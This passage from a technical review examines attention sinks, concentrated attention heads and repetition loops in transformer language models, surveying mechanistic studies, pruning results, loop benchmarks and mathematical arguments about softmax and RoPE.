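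Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced the consequences through Llama-2-7B. The first token's unaveraged output stands out, and a few neurons in an early feed-forward network respond to it strongly. One of them, neuron 7890, hardly responds to other tokens. Its output goes mainly to a handful of coordinates, which take on very large values known as massive activations. From around layer 2, the vector representing the first token becomes very long, and attention to that token jumps in the same layer.

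Before each attention layer, the model rescales every representation to a standard size, so if a few coordinates are huge, the rest shrink. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys are unusually short but point in much the same direction as other tokens' queries. A dot product depends on both length and direction, so a short key can still score highly if its direction is close to the query's. For example, a key of half the normal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the query scores eight times as high as a key of normal length with a similarity of 0.05.

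Li and colleagues also turned a token at position 10 into a sink, either by stopping it from attending to anything before it or by amplifying the difference between its attention output and the average output. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not create a sink. This is good causal evidence that, in Llama-2-7B, the lack of averaging creates the sink and being first matters only because it prevents averaging.

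The small value vectors develop during training. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a task in which most characters follow fixed transition probabilities, but after a "t", an "e" or a space, the model must copy the character that came before it. In a one-head model, the head did the copying and put its attention weight on the opening marker everywhere else. Where there is nothing to copy, anything the head adds makes the prediction worse. Training therefore moves the head's weight toward the token whose value vector harms the prediction least, then shrinks that vector further, which makes the token an even better place for unused weight.

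The same two trends appeared in saved versions of OLMo-7B from different stages of training. In layer 24, the combined attention weight on the first token and the periods rose quickly and settled between 0.9 and 1, while the value vectors of these tokens shrank. This evidence is from a single prompt of two short sentences about summer and winter.

GPT-2 creates its sink differently. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's representation. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the first feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations in three coordinates. The key weights turn these into a key that matches the query bias, a constant part of every query, so every later token gives the first position a high score.

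They tested each part by disabling it on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from ordinary language, math problems and code. Normally, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention in layers 4 to 11. Setting the query bias to zero cut this share to 25%, and replacing the first token's position vector with the one for position 2 cut it to 2%. Erasing the first token's identity while keeping its position vector left the share at 56%.

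Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that no single circuit explains sinks in all transformers, because each of these parts is missing from some models that still have sinks. Many models have no query bias, some have no position vectors, and some experimental ones have no feed-forward networks, which also rules out Llama-2's neurons as a universal cause. The team ran experiments only on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and took the counterexamples from earlier work, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute a universal mechanism. A claim that heads collapse by one mechanism in all looping models could be refuted the same way, since even sinks, which are much better documented, have several mechanisms.

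### Sinks in the middle of a text

In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fed long solutions to math problems into models from 11 families. They looked for tokens whose representations had come to point in almost the same direction as the first token's (cosine similarity above 0.95). They call these tokens secondary sinks, and some appeared thousands of tokens into the text.

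In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved normally until the feed-forward network in layer 22 turned them into attention sinks. Secondary sinks like these last between 2 and 22 layers and draw less attention than the first token. They tend to be tokens with little meaning, and they appear where attention to the first token is weakest.

Wong and colleagues searched 11 model families for concentrated heads but list only six that have them, all versions of Qwen. The list omits their main example, a DeepSeek model that is also built on Qwen. Llama 3.1, Phi-4, Mathstral and CodeLlama had none. Small base models showed few or none, while models with extra training on mathematics showed more.

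A secondary sink would leave a vertical stripe in the middle of an attention map even without a loop. Secondary sinks could also explain the stripes in *LoopGuard* if its maps come from Qwen3-1.7B, though that model may be too small to have strong ones.

### Heads that read recent text

Sinks at the start of a text are easy to distinguish from head locking if the map shows the whole text. Heads that normally attend to recent tokens are harder to distinguish from it. In GPT-2 Small, 69 of the 144 heads give more weight on average to the previous token than to a token at any other distance. For most of them, this preference is weak. The strongest is in a layer 4 head, which gives the previous token about 100 times as much weight as the next most favored distance.

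Such heads partly rely on tokens being unable to attend to later ones. Several early heads in GPT-2 Small give higher scores to positions further along in the text but a low score to the current token. Since later tokens are unavailable, the previous token scores highest. The head in layer 4 combines information from these less precise heads to attend precisely to the previous token.

Induction heads depend on this information to copy text. When GPT-2 Small repeats the words "ninja turtle pirate", it gives "turtle" a probability of 99% after "ninja". Shifting the layer-4 head's attention so that "pirate" seems to follow "ninja", and doubling the head's output, makes "pirate" the most likely next word at 65%. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one recent token can therefore be essential to copying text.

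In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) studied how such preferences develop in GPT-2 models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models 500 common tokens in random order, followed by the same 500 again. After training, most heads favored recent tokens, early tokens, tokens near the previous occurrence of the current one, or some mixture of these. On Wikipedia text, layers near the input typically favored recent and early tokens, while layers near the output favored both recent tokens and those near the previous occurrence.

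These are preferences, and many are weak. The scores that Mistry and colleagues plotted are not shares of attention, so a clear slope toward recent tokens does not imply that a head has narrowed onto them. Their test for induction heads is also generous, since a head passes if its score is higher one token after the earlier occurrence than at the ten distances on either side. An untrained GPT-2 Small had four heads that passed. After training on 10 billion tokens it had 39, but their average induction score was only 0.05.

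Many heads attend more to recent text, so a researcher can easily find a few that would look locked onto a narrow span whether or not the text repeats.

### Whether concentrated heads are idle

A head attending to a sink adds almost nothing at that step. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* describes a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. In the example text, the marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head adds little except after an apostrophe.

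Other heads become active for a whole type of text. In Llama 2-7B, Guo and colleagues found that head 25 in layer 16 attends mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles but to other tokens in code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code and had little effect on Wikipedia. If a model loops while writing JSON and the control text is prose, a head like this one would shift away from the first token only in the looping run, and the loop might be blamed for a change caused by the format.

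Averages over a text can hide these brief periods of activity. If a head gives the first token 97% of its weight at 95 positions out of 100 and 5% at the other five, its average is 92%. The head would pass even the stricter threshold of 0.8, although it might do something important at those five positions.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested how many heads are idle. For each question in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, they set the outputs of the least active heads to zero and checked the model's accuracy. They tried 12 measures for choosing these heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. When they chose heads by their attention to the first token, they could switch off an average of 4.6% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. With the best of the other measures for each model, the average was 12.2%. The most reliable measure was usually the size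 of a head's output compared with other heads in its layer. Picking the best measure separately for each model somewhat inflates the 12.2%, but the gap is large in most models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they could switch off 8.6% of heads using attention to the first token and 17.1% using the best other measure.

The 8.6% is far below the 99% sink rate in the closely related LLaMA3-8B. Even allowing for the different texts, most heads that count as sink heads at a threshold of 0.3 can't be idle. A head that puts an average weight of 0.5 on the first token still puts half its weight on other tokens.

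Permanently removing heads gives similar results, but the damage has to be measured carefully. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) pruned the heads with the highest average weight on the opening marker. The third column gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems in which the model has to write out its answer.

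| Model | Pruned for multiple choice | Multiple-choice accuracy | GSM8K accuracy with 12.5% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% |

Qwen3-4B lost less than one point on the multiple-choice tests but more than half its accuracy on the math problems. On a multiple-choice test, the model only has to choose among a few given answers, but when it writes out a solution, each small error can affect what follows. Loops also arise in long generated text, so a head that seems dispensable on a multiple-choice test could still affect whether a model loops.

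Sok and colleagues regard high sink scores as a good sign of redundancy, which seems to contradict Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. But Sok and colleagues compare the score mainly with pruning methods based on weights and activations, and they accept larger losses in accuracy. Pruning 25% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its MMLU score from 65.3% to 52.4%, so their results don't suggest that a quarter of the model's heads do nothing.

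The pruning results also fit with the damage that window attention causes. A model can lose some of its most concentrated heads without much harm because a resting head's output is already close to zero. It can still fail when window attention removes the token those heads rest on, because the heads remain and their weight shifts to tokens with larger value vectors.

On ordinary text, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B give one token more than 30% of their weight on average, so concentration alone can't mark a failure. A test using that threshold would also miss a head that moved its weight from the first token to a recent phrase, because the head would already have been flagged before the move.

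## How often different models loop

Most transformers have many concentrated heads, but they differ widely in how often they loop. On the same prompts, one model can loop in a quarter of its runs while another of about the same size almost never does. Changing the prompts can also take a single model from never looping to looping in a fifth of its runs. Any cause of looping shared by all transformers would have to account for these differences.

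### Problems designed to cause loops

*Circular Reasoning* contains the broadest survey, which tested 20 open models and six commercial ones on the reasoning LoopBench. The benchmark has seven tasks with 100 problems each. Three are the square roots, Tower of Hanoi and liar puzzles already mentioned. The other four are long division, Newton's method for finding roots, finding a path through a grid, and puzzles about what other people know. GPT-5 generated the problems, and models are given a standard instruction to write out every step.

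The table shows the lowest and highest rates in each group of models. The first three columns of figures cover the reasoning LoopBench and separate digit loops from sentence loops. AIME 2025 is a high-school mathematics contest with 30 problems, and the SuperGPQA column covers 200 graduate-level questions.

| Models | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Either kind | AIME 2025 | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
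| Open reasoning models | 9–30% | 4–45% | 15–62% | 0–10% | 0–7.5% |
| Base and instruction-tuned models | 14–25% | 0–3% | 16–25% | 0–3% | 0–1.5% |
| Commercial models | 4–19% | 0–5% | 5–23% | 0–3% | 0–1% |

The high rates come from problems that the researchers chose for causing loops. On AIME, even the worst models looped on only three problems in 30, and most of the commercial models never looped on either of the ordinary tests.

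The commercial models did better than the open reasoning models, but the comparison isn't quite fair because their settings differed. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, while the commercial models ran on their makers' default settings. Temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, matters a lot for some models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 92% of cases at 0.1, 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1.0. At the same temperatures, Phi-4-reasoning went from 53% to 41% and back up to 48%, because its numerical loops became more common as the temperature rose.

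Some of the problems are also defective. Of the seven sample problems that the researchers published, one for each task, at least three could produce loops for reasons that have little to do with the model:

- One asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. At one token per digit, that exceeds the benchmark's 500-token threshold for a numerical loop, so a model would fail by answering correctly.
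- One asks for a path through a grid in which each move changes the sum of the coordinates by 1. The path must start at a sum of 0 and end at 36 without visiting any point in between whose sum is divisible by 3. No such path exists, because every path has to pass through a sum of 3.
- In one, 16 logicians can each see the other numbers in their row and know that the row adds up to 50. They could all work out their own numbers immediately, but the problem says that none of them can for 35 rounds.

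These samples may not be typical of all 700 problems, but some of the statement loops probably come from problems that have no solution.

For a theory about attention heads, the most useful comparison is between models with the same architecture, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. These two have the same number of heads in the same arrangement and differ only in their training. They had numerical loops at almost the same rate, 19% and 18%, but the DeepSeek model had statement loops in 37% of cases and the Qwen model in none. The architecture alone therefore can't explain the statement loops, but the heads could still be the cause, because training also changes what they do. Part of the gap may be due to length, since reasoning models write more and have more chances to start repeating themselves.

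### Newer models and ordinary formats

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* has figures for four 2026 models from Gemma 4, Google's family of open models. The researchers ran each model 16 times on each of eight prompts that ask for factual lists, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of *The Wire*. The models looped in 8% to 11% of runs.

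Those averages combine prompts with very different loop rates. Without its thinking mode, the smallest model looped in seven of eight runs on the constellations. The largest looped in five of eight runs on *The Wire* with thinking on and in none with it off. When the researchers asked for all U.S. states or all chemical elements, none of the four models looped in a combined 128 runs. The models could presumably recite these lists more easily, which suggests that loops start when a model runs out of items it can recall.

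Chen and Wang found that output format also matters. They asked models for prose and for structured output such as JSON, tables and logs, using the settings that each model's developers recommend. Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose runs and 21% of its structured runs, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of its prose runs and 16% of its structured runs. Chen and Wang also counted how many of 360 structured runs looped until the 3,000-token limit. The count was 86 for Qwen3-8B, 54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1 for Gemma-2-9B.

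Gemma-2-9B hardly ever entered a loop, even though it favored continuing one more strongly than any of the other 10 models in another test. They gave the models prompts containing up to 200 copies of a passage and measured how strongly each favored continuing the repetition. The typical odds ranged from about 400 to one for Llama-3.2-3B to about 66 million to one for Gemma-2-9B. Head locking might explain why loops last, but it wouldn't explain why some models fall into them so much more often than others.

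### Loops from errors in learning

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of looping that doesn't require attention to collapse in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, sampling 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures with no repetition penalty. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens) appeared in it at least 20 times.

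Every model looped under greedy decoding, in 4% to 76% of answers, and looped less at higher temperatures. For most models, harder problems caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

OpenThinker3-1.5B was distilled from QwQ-32B, meaning that its developers trained it on text from the larger model. With greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra loops to errors in what the student learned.

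They examined one of these loops by cutting off the student's answer where its final loop began and letting both models continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped again, and none of the teacher's did. They then took 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for key steps toward the solution. It found a key step in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations and in one of the student's. On another problem, the student had repeated a mistake several times before the cut, and the teacher got stuck in all five of its greedy continuations, which suggests that a better model can also get stuck when the text it continues is confused enough.

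The Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception, looping more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." This fits poorly with the idea in *Circular Reasoning* that loops begin when a model can't solve the problem.

#### How a hard step produces a loop

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways in which learning errors can cause loops. In the first, the model has to choose between a useful step that is hard to identify and an easy step that goes back over old ground. Suppose the teacher goes back with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the one correct step, but the student can't tell that step apart from $n-1$ others. If the student goes back with probability $q_0$ and takes step $i$ with probability $q_i$, training minimizes

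$$-p\ln q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i .$$

The minimum is at $q_0=p$ and $q_i=(1-p)/n$. With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 0.7, but the student gives each of the five possible steps a probability of only 0.14. Going back still has a probability of 0.3, so the student goes back under greedy decoding. If nothing in the new text helps it identify the correct step, it goes back every time. The derivation applies to any model trained to predict text in this way, even one without attention heads.

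The team tested this by training a transformer with 85 million parameters on walks through a star-shaped graph. Each walk went from a start point to a hub with five arms, one of which led to the goal, and at every point it had a 30% chance of returning to the start. Under greedy decoding, the model mostly shuttled between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, although choosing an arm at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the arms were shorter, and the right one was therefore easier to learn, the loops all but disappeared. (These figures are from a corrected version of the paper, for which the team retrained the small models after fixing an error in how they handled padding.)

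Raising the temperature reduced the loops but not the underlying errors. In a variant where the training walks sometimes went down a wrong arm, the model needed an average of 67 steps at temperature 1, compared with 25 for a model that had learned the task perfectly.

#### How small errors persist

In the second mechanism, no step is hard to learn. The training walks followed the five arms at random, so the model should have given each a probability of 0.2. Instead it slightly favored some arms, and tended to favor the same ones each time it returned to the hub. Its first choice stayed the same in 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a loop, and the model reached the goal in only 44% of cases, compared with about 99% when it chose with some randomness. Its second choice also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never selects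 the second choice, so the persistence can't come only from the model copying its own earlier moves.

Pipis and colleagues attribute this persistence to a bias in transformers but don't trace it to any component, so attention heads may well contribute to it. Heads could also have a role in their account of how loops strengthen. When one in every 1,000 training examples was a walk that looped between the start and the hub, the trained model became nearly certain to keep looping once it had looped for a while. Without those examples, its probability of looping again stayed roughly constant. Heads presumably detect that the walk has been looping, but the growing certainty came from what the model had learned about repetitive text, so the V-shaped attention described earlier is not the only possible explanation for it.

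### Do smaller models loop more?

Xu et al. and Pipis et al. both report that smaller models loop more, while *Circular Reasoning* reports no significant link between size and looping. Xu et al. base their claim on a plot of surviving runs, in which larger models survive longer, but the text doesn't name the models or give their survival rates. Their main results can't settle the question either, because both of their small models looped in more than 93% of runs with an ordinary KV cache.

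The other studies give enough detail to compare models within a family.

| Models, from smallest to largest | Test | Share of runs that loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, 7B, 32B | AIME, greedy (Pipis and colleagues) | 76%, 49%, 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B, 7B | AIME, greedy (Pipis and colleagues) | 30%, 10% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, 14B, 32B | Statement loops (*Circular Reasoning*) | 45%, 37%, 36% |
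| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, 14B, 32B | Numerical loops (*Circular Reasoning*) | 17%, 19%, 14% |
| Qwen3 8B, 14B, 32B | Statement loops (*Circular Reasoning*) | 10%, 5%, 4% |
| Qwen3 8B, 14B, 32B | Numerical loops (*Circular Reasoning*) | 19%, 22%, 26% |
| Qwen3 4B, 8B | Structured output, to the limit (Chen and Wang) | 16%, 24% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B, 26B, 31B | Factual lists (*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*) | 10%, 11%, 8%, 11% |

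Separating the two kinds of loop resolves much of the disagreement. On the reasoning LoopBench, larger models in both families have fewer statement loops, which agrees with the AIME results. Qwen3's numerical loops increase with model size, so its total stays near 30%. The reason for the increase is unclear, but larger models might more faithfully follow the instruction to write out hundreds of digits, which would give them more opportunities to loop.

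Qwen3's numerical loops become more common with size at all three temperatures the researchers tried, so temperature doesn't explain the increase. The repetition penalty may explain some of the difference between the studies. The penalty does little to favor one digit over another in a long calculation, because all ten digits soon appear and receive it. A sentence has many more alternatives, so the penalty probably suppressed statement loops more than numerical ones in *Circular Reasoning*. That would make a trend in statement loops harder to see in the totals.

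The model family matters too. Looping declines most clearly with size in the R1-Distill-Qwen and OpenThinker3 models, which learned from a teacher's text. The learning-error explanation predicts this, because a small student has less capacity to learn the hard steps. Pipis and colleagues reproduced the decline with their graph task. On a version that a 12-layer model learned almost perfectly, a two-layer model returned to the start about 10 times per run and a one-layer model about 53 times. The Gemma 4 models show no such decline, and Qwen3-8B looped more than Qwen3-4B on structured output.

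The limit on output length also affects the comparison. If a tenth of the remaining runs collapsed in every 1,000 tokens, 77% would reach the 2,500-token limit that Xu and colleagues used without collapsing, but only 4% would reach the 30,000 tokens that Pipis and colleagues allowed. A larger model can therefore run longer before looping and still loop in the end. The Gemma 4 figures in the table are for a limit of 1,536 tokens. When the researchers raised the limit to between 4,000 and 8,000, the two larger models often fell into long cycles of self-correction on difficult factual prompts.

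Smaller models seem to loop more than larger ones on hard reasoning problems, at least when both were trained on the same kind of data. This isn't good evidence that their attention heads collapse onto narrow spans more readily, because we would expect the same trend if smaller models simply learned less well from that data.

### Repetition without a verbatim loop

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* calls these cycles of self-correction "doom looping". In one example, the 31-billion-parameter model generates thousands of tokens about the title of one television episode, repeatedly rejecting its answer and starting again. Some of these runs end in exact repetition, but others keep changing the wording until they reach the limit.

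The smaller Gemma 4 models more often produce what the researchers call a soft loop. When the smallest model listed the constellations, its first 47 entries were mostly correct. It then gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88, while the numbering continued.

Whether such outputs count as loops depends on the definition. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts an output as a loop only if its wording recurs, allowing for small substitutions, and it reaches the length limit. It puts endless reconsideration without recurring wording in a separate category. Xu and colleagues used a detector based on low word variety, and they acknowledge that it may miss text that repeats the same meaning in different words.

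These choices can change the results considerably. On the same 400 outputs from Qwen3.5-4B, one detector found 181 loops and another found 74. The researchers drew the prompts from a pool that tends to cause loops, so neither figure is a normal rate. When Pipis and colleagues relaxed their definition to a 10-gram that appears ten times, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read some of the newly flagged answers and found that nearly all were false positives, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

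Head locking could plausibly explain the constellation list, because each line is almost a copy of the one before. It explains doom looping less well. A head that kept copying from one short span would tend to reproduce its wording, but in these runs the wording changes while the unresolved question stays the same.

A model's answers to the same prompt can also lack diversity from one run to the next. Preference training, which rewards a model for the kind of answer that people rate highly, can make these answers very similar. For example, a model might tell nearly the same joke in ten separate conversations without repeating itself within any of them. Attention concentrating on recent output can't explain this similarity, because each run starts with no output. Attention could still play a role if preference training made heads concentrate on the same parts of the prompt every time. Testing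 that would require comparing the same heads on the same prompts before and after preference training, rather than recording attention during a loop.

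## What the mathematics shows about concentration and loops

Mathematical results about attention show what a head must do under stated assumptions. Some explain why healthy models concentrate attention on the first token. Others predict that attention will concentrate a good deal once a text repeats, even when the head doesn't change.

### Why an idle head needs a sink

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head must assign weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that this constraint forces an attention sink to form for one kind of task.

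The task imitates heads that are active only when a particular signal appears, such as the head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. Every text begins with an opening marker and contains one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all token vectors so far, excluding the marker. At every other position, it must output zero.

The strongest result concerns a single softmax head. For any strength of sink, such as 99% of the weight on the marker, a head whose worst error on the task is small enough will almost certainly give the marker at least that much weight at every position except the trigger.

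The start of a text shows why. At the first position, the marker can attend only to itself, so its value vector is the head's output and must be close to zero. Suppose the largest permitted error is 0.01 and ordinary tokens have value vectors of length 1. At the second position, the head divides its weight between the marker and an ordinary token. The marker can offset at most 0.01 of that token's contribution, and the permitted error allows another 0.01, so the contribution can't exceed 0.02. The token's weight is therefore at most 2%, and the marker gets at least 98%.

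In longer texts, the contributions of several tokens might cancel out. Ran-Milo handles this case by noting that adding a token to a text never raises the softmax weight on the tokens already there. A token with a large weight in a long text would therefore have at least as large a weight in a short one, where there is little to cancel its contribution. The head could still shrink the value vectors of ordinary tokens to almost nothing, but then it could not output their average at the trigger.

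The sink is unnecessary if attention weights don't have to sum to 1. Ran-Milo constructed a head that solves the task exactly with no weight on the marker. It uses ReLU attention, which turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't require the weights to sum to 1. Trained models behaved the same way on texts of 16 tokens. At ordinary positions, models with softmax put nearly all their weight on the marker, while models with ReLU put almost none there.

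The result for deeper models is weaker. It guarantees a strong sink in at least one layer, at one or more ordinary positions, but doesn't identify the layer. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave the marker almost no weight, while other heads had strong sinks. The proofs also leave out skip connections and feed-forward networks, although the larger trained models had skip connections.

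This is good evidence that a head can give one token nearly all its weight because it is working properly, but it doesn't explain head locking. The sink in the theorem is the opening marker, and the other tokens have random content that never repeats, so the theorem doesn't predict where the weight would go in a loop.

### How sinks limit mixing

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* offers a different reason for sinks, that they limit the mixing that makes tokens' representations alike. The paper limits how far a small change in one token can spread. With one head per layer, the limit is

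$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^L\sum_{i=k_0\to k_1\to\cdots\to k_L=j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar a^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell,k_{\ell-1}} .$$

The left side measures how much token $j$'s representation after $L$ layers changes when token $i$'s initial representation changes slightly. The right side adds up every route that information can take from $i$ to $j$, with one step per layer. At each step, information either moves to a later token or stays where it is. For each step, $\bar a$ is the attention weight, plus 1 if the information stays on the same token, because the skip connection carries it forward. The constant $C$ bounds how much a single layer can amplify a change. With several heads, the bound uses the sum of their weights.

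When a two-layer model processes an opening marker followed by tokens A and B, a change in A can reach B by two routes. It can move to B in the first layer and stay there, or stay at A and move to B in the second layer. If every token spreads its attention weight evenly, the two routes add up to 0.94. If A and B each give the marker 90% of their weight and divide the rest evenly, the total is 0.11.

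The first token suits this role because it can't attend to anything later, so no change in A can reach B through the marker. A recent token doesn't block changes this way. If B gives A 90% of its weight and splits the rest evenly between the marker and itself, while A still gives the marker 90%, the total is 1.94. A sink and a locked head can therefore have the same attention entropy but opposite effects on mixing.

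The bound is only an upper limit, so a high value allows strong mixing but does not prove that any occurs. The derivation also treats attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would change its query and key too.

To test the idea, the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change affected other tokens' representations much more without the opening marker. This supports the argument, but the test used only one pair of texts. Removing the marker can also disrupt a model that relies on it, regardless of any effect on mixing.

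Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the texts. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and much more common in models trained on longer ones, though all the models predicted text about equally well. The mixing argument predicts this, because longer texts provide more routes for information. The idle-head argument fits the result less well, since Ran-Milo proved that sinks are necessary even in very short texts. Perhaps the short-text models had few heads that needed to switch off, or their heads canceled each other's output.

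### What repetition does to RoPE scores

Xu and colleagues use the properties of RoPE to explain why a loop persists. Let $q_t^{(b)}$ and $k_i^{(b)}$ be the $b$-th pairs of coordinates in the query and key before rotation, $\omega_b$ the speed at which that pair rotates, and $R$ a rotation by the given angle. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt d$, the score between the current position $t$ and an earlier position $i$ is

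$$s_{t,i}=\sum_{b=1}^{d/2}(q_t^{(b)})^\top R(\omega_b(i-t))\,k_i^{(b)} .$$

Now suppose the text repeats every $P$ tokens and the unrotated queries and keys repeat with it, so that $q_t\approx q_{t-P}$ and $k_i\approx k_{i-P}$. Moving both positions back by $P$ leaves the distance between them unchanged, so every rotation stays the same. It follows that

$$s_{t,i}\approx\sum_{b=1}^{d/2}(q_{t-P}^{(b)})^\top R(\omega_b(i-t))\,k_{i-P}^{(b)}=s_{t-P,i-P}.$$

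In a loop of five tokens, for example, the score between positions 110 and 106 is nearly the same as the score between positions 105 and 101.

Xu and colleagues also bound the error. If the queries differ by at most $\delta_q$ from one cycle to the next, and the keys by at most $\delta_k$, then

$$|s_{t,i}-s_{t-P,i-P}|\le\sum_{b=1}^{d/2}\left(\|k_{i-P}^{(b)}\|\,\delta_q+\|q_{t-P}^{(b)}\|\,\delta_k+\delta_q\delta_k\right).$$

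If a head has 128 coordinates, each of the 64 pairs has length 1, and both differences are 0.01, the bound is 64 × 0.0201, or about 1.29. The usual division by $\sqrt{128}$ reduces this to 0.11, so the error changes a token's exponentiated score by about 12% at most.

The derivation is sound, but it can't explain how a loop starts because it assumes that queries and keys already repeat, which they do because the text is repeating. Xu and colleagues introduce this assumption as a description of decoding after collapse.

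The result also does not imply that attention is narrow, since a head that gives every token the same score satisfies it perfectly. The lemma concerns scores rather than attention weights, which also depend on all the other tokens. If the text grows from 1,000 to 1,030 tokens, each weight in a head with equal scores falls from 0.1% to 0.097%, although no score has changed. To keep the weights steady, Xu and colleagues also assume, rather than prove, that attention has already concentrated on a short stretch at the end of the text.

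They conclude that the head's output becomes nearly constant from step to step. The lemma supports only a weaker claim, that the output is similar at the same point in each cycle. The output can still change from token to token within a cycle, as it presumably must if the head helps produce a sentence.

#### Whether the loop is stable

A repeating pattern is stable if small disturbances die away. If each cycle multiplies a disturbance by 0.8, only about 11% of it remains after ten cycles, whereas a factor of 1.05 makes it grow by 63%. Xu and colleagues argue that a loop is guaranteed to be stable if, near the loop, the model's update shrinks disturbances in every direction that leads away from the repeating states. They call this argument a sketch, and they don't prove that any transformer meets the condition or measure the shrinkage in the models they tested.

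It also isn't clear that this is the right kind of stability. With a full KV cache, the stored keys and values depend only on the tokens so far. Under greedy decoding, a small change in the model's internal state has no lasting effect on the output unless it changes which token is most probable. A loop could therefore persist without any shrinkage, as long as its next token remained more probable than the alternatives. A more useful calculation would show how that difference in probability changes as the repeated text accumulates.

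Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide part of the missing argument in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*. They consider a prompt with a fixed beginning, a passage repeated $N$ times and a fixed ending. In the first layer, identical tokens have identical keys and values, so each copy of the passage has the same keys and values. The RoPE scores vary with distance as a sum of a fixed number of waves, and the averages of the scores' exponentials converge as $N$ grows, so each head's output approaches a limit. The representations of later copies therefore become nearly identical, and the same reasoning applies to the next layer.

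Hu and colleagues thus derive, from the repeated text alone, the near-repetition that Xu and colleagues assume. They also prove that the next-token probabilities approach a limit, provided the model uses only RoPE for position, its representations stay bounded and its context window is infinite. On one set of questions, they tested six models by repeating a claimed answer 1,000 times. Between 93% and 99.5% of the attention layers had settled to within a tolerance of 10%, and between 48% and 87% to within 1%.

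The probability of another copy could settle at 0.99 or at 0.3, depending on the passage and the model, so the existence of a limit doesn't mean that the model will continue the repetition. In the experiments, repeating a claimed answer changed some predictions almost immediately and never changed others. On this view, a loop persists when the limit favors another copy, and the proof doesn't require any head to attend to a narrow span.

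### Concentration by counting

Repetition can also concentrate attention through simple arithmetic. Suppose a head gives a score of 5 to tokens that match its query and 0 to all others. Each match then counts $e^5$, or about 148, times as much as any other token. If there are $m$ matches and 1,000 other tokens, the matches receive

$$\frac{m\,e^5}{1000+m\,e^5}$$

of the weight.

| Matching tokens | Total weight on matches | Weight on each match | Attention entropy |
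|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 12.9% | 6.40 |
| 5 | 43% | 8.5% | 5.33 |
| 20 | 75% | 3.7% | 4.55 |
| 100 | 94% | 0.9% | 4.99 |

The head follows the same rule in every row. Its attention concentrates only because the text contains more matches for its query. As matches accumulate, the total weight on them rises while the weight on each one falls. Entropy is higher with 100 matches than with 20 because the head spreads its weight over more copies.

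If all the matches are in recent output, a researcher who measures only total attention weight will see what looks like a head locking onto that output. This could explain some of the rise in attention that *Circular Reasoning* reports, as could the growing share of repeated text.

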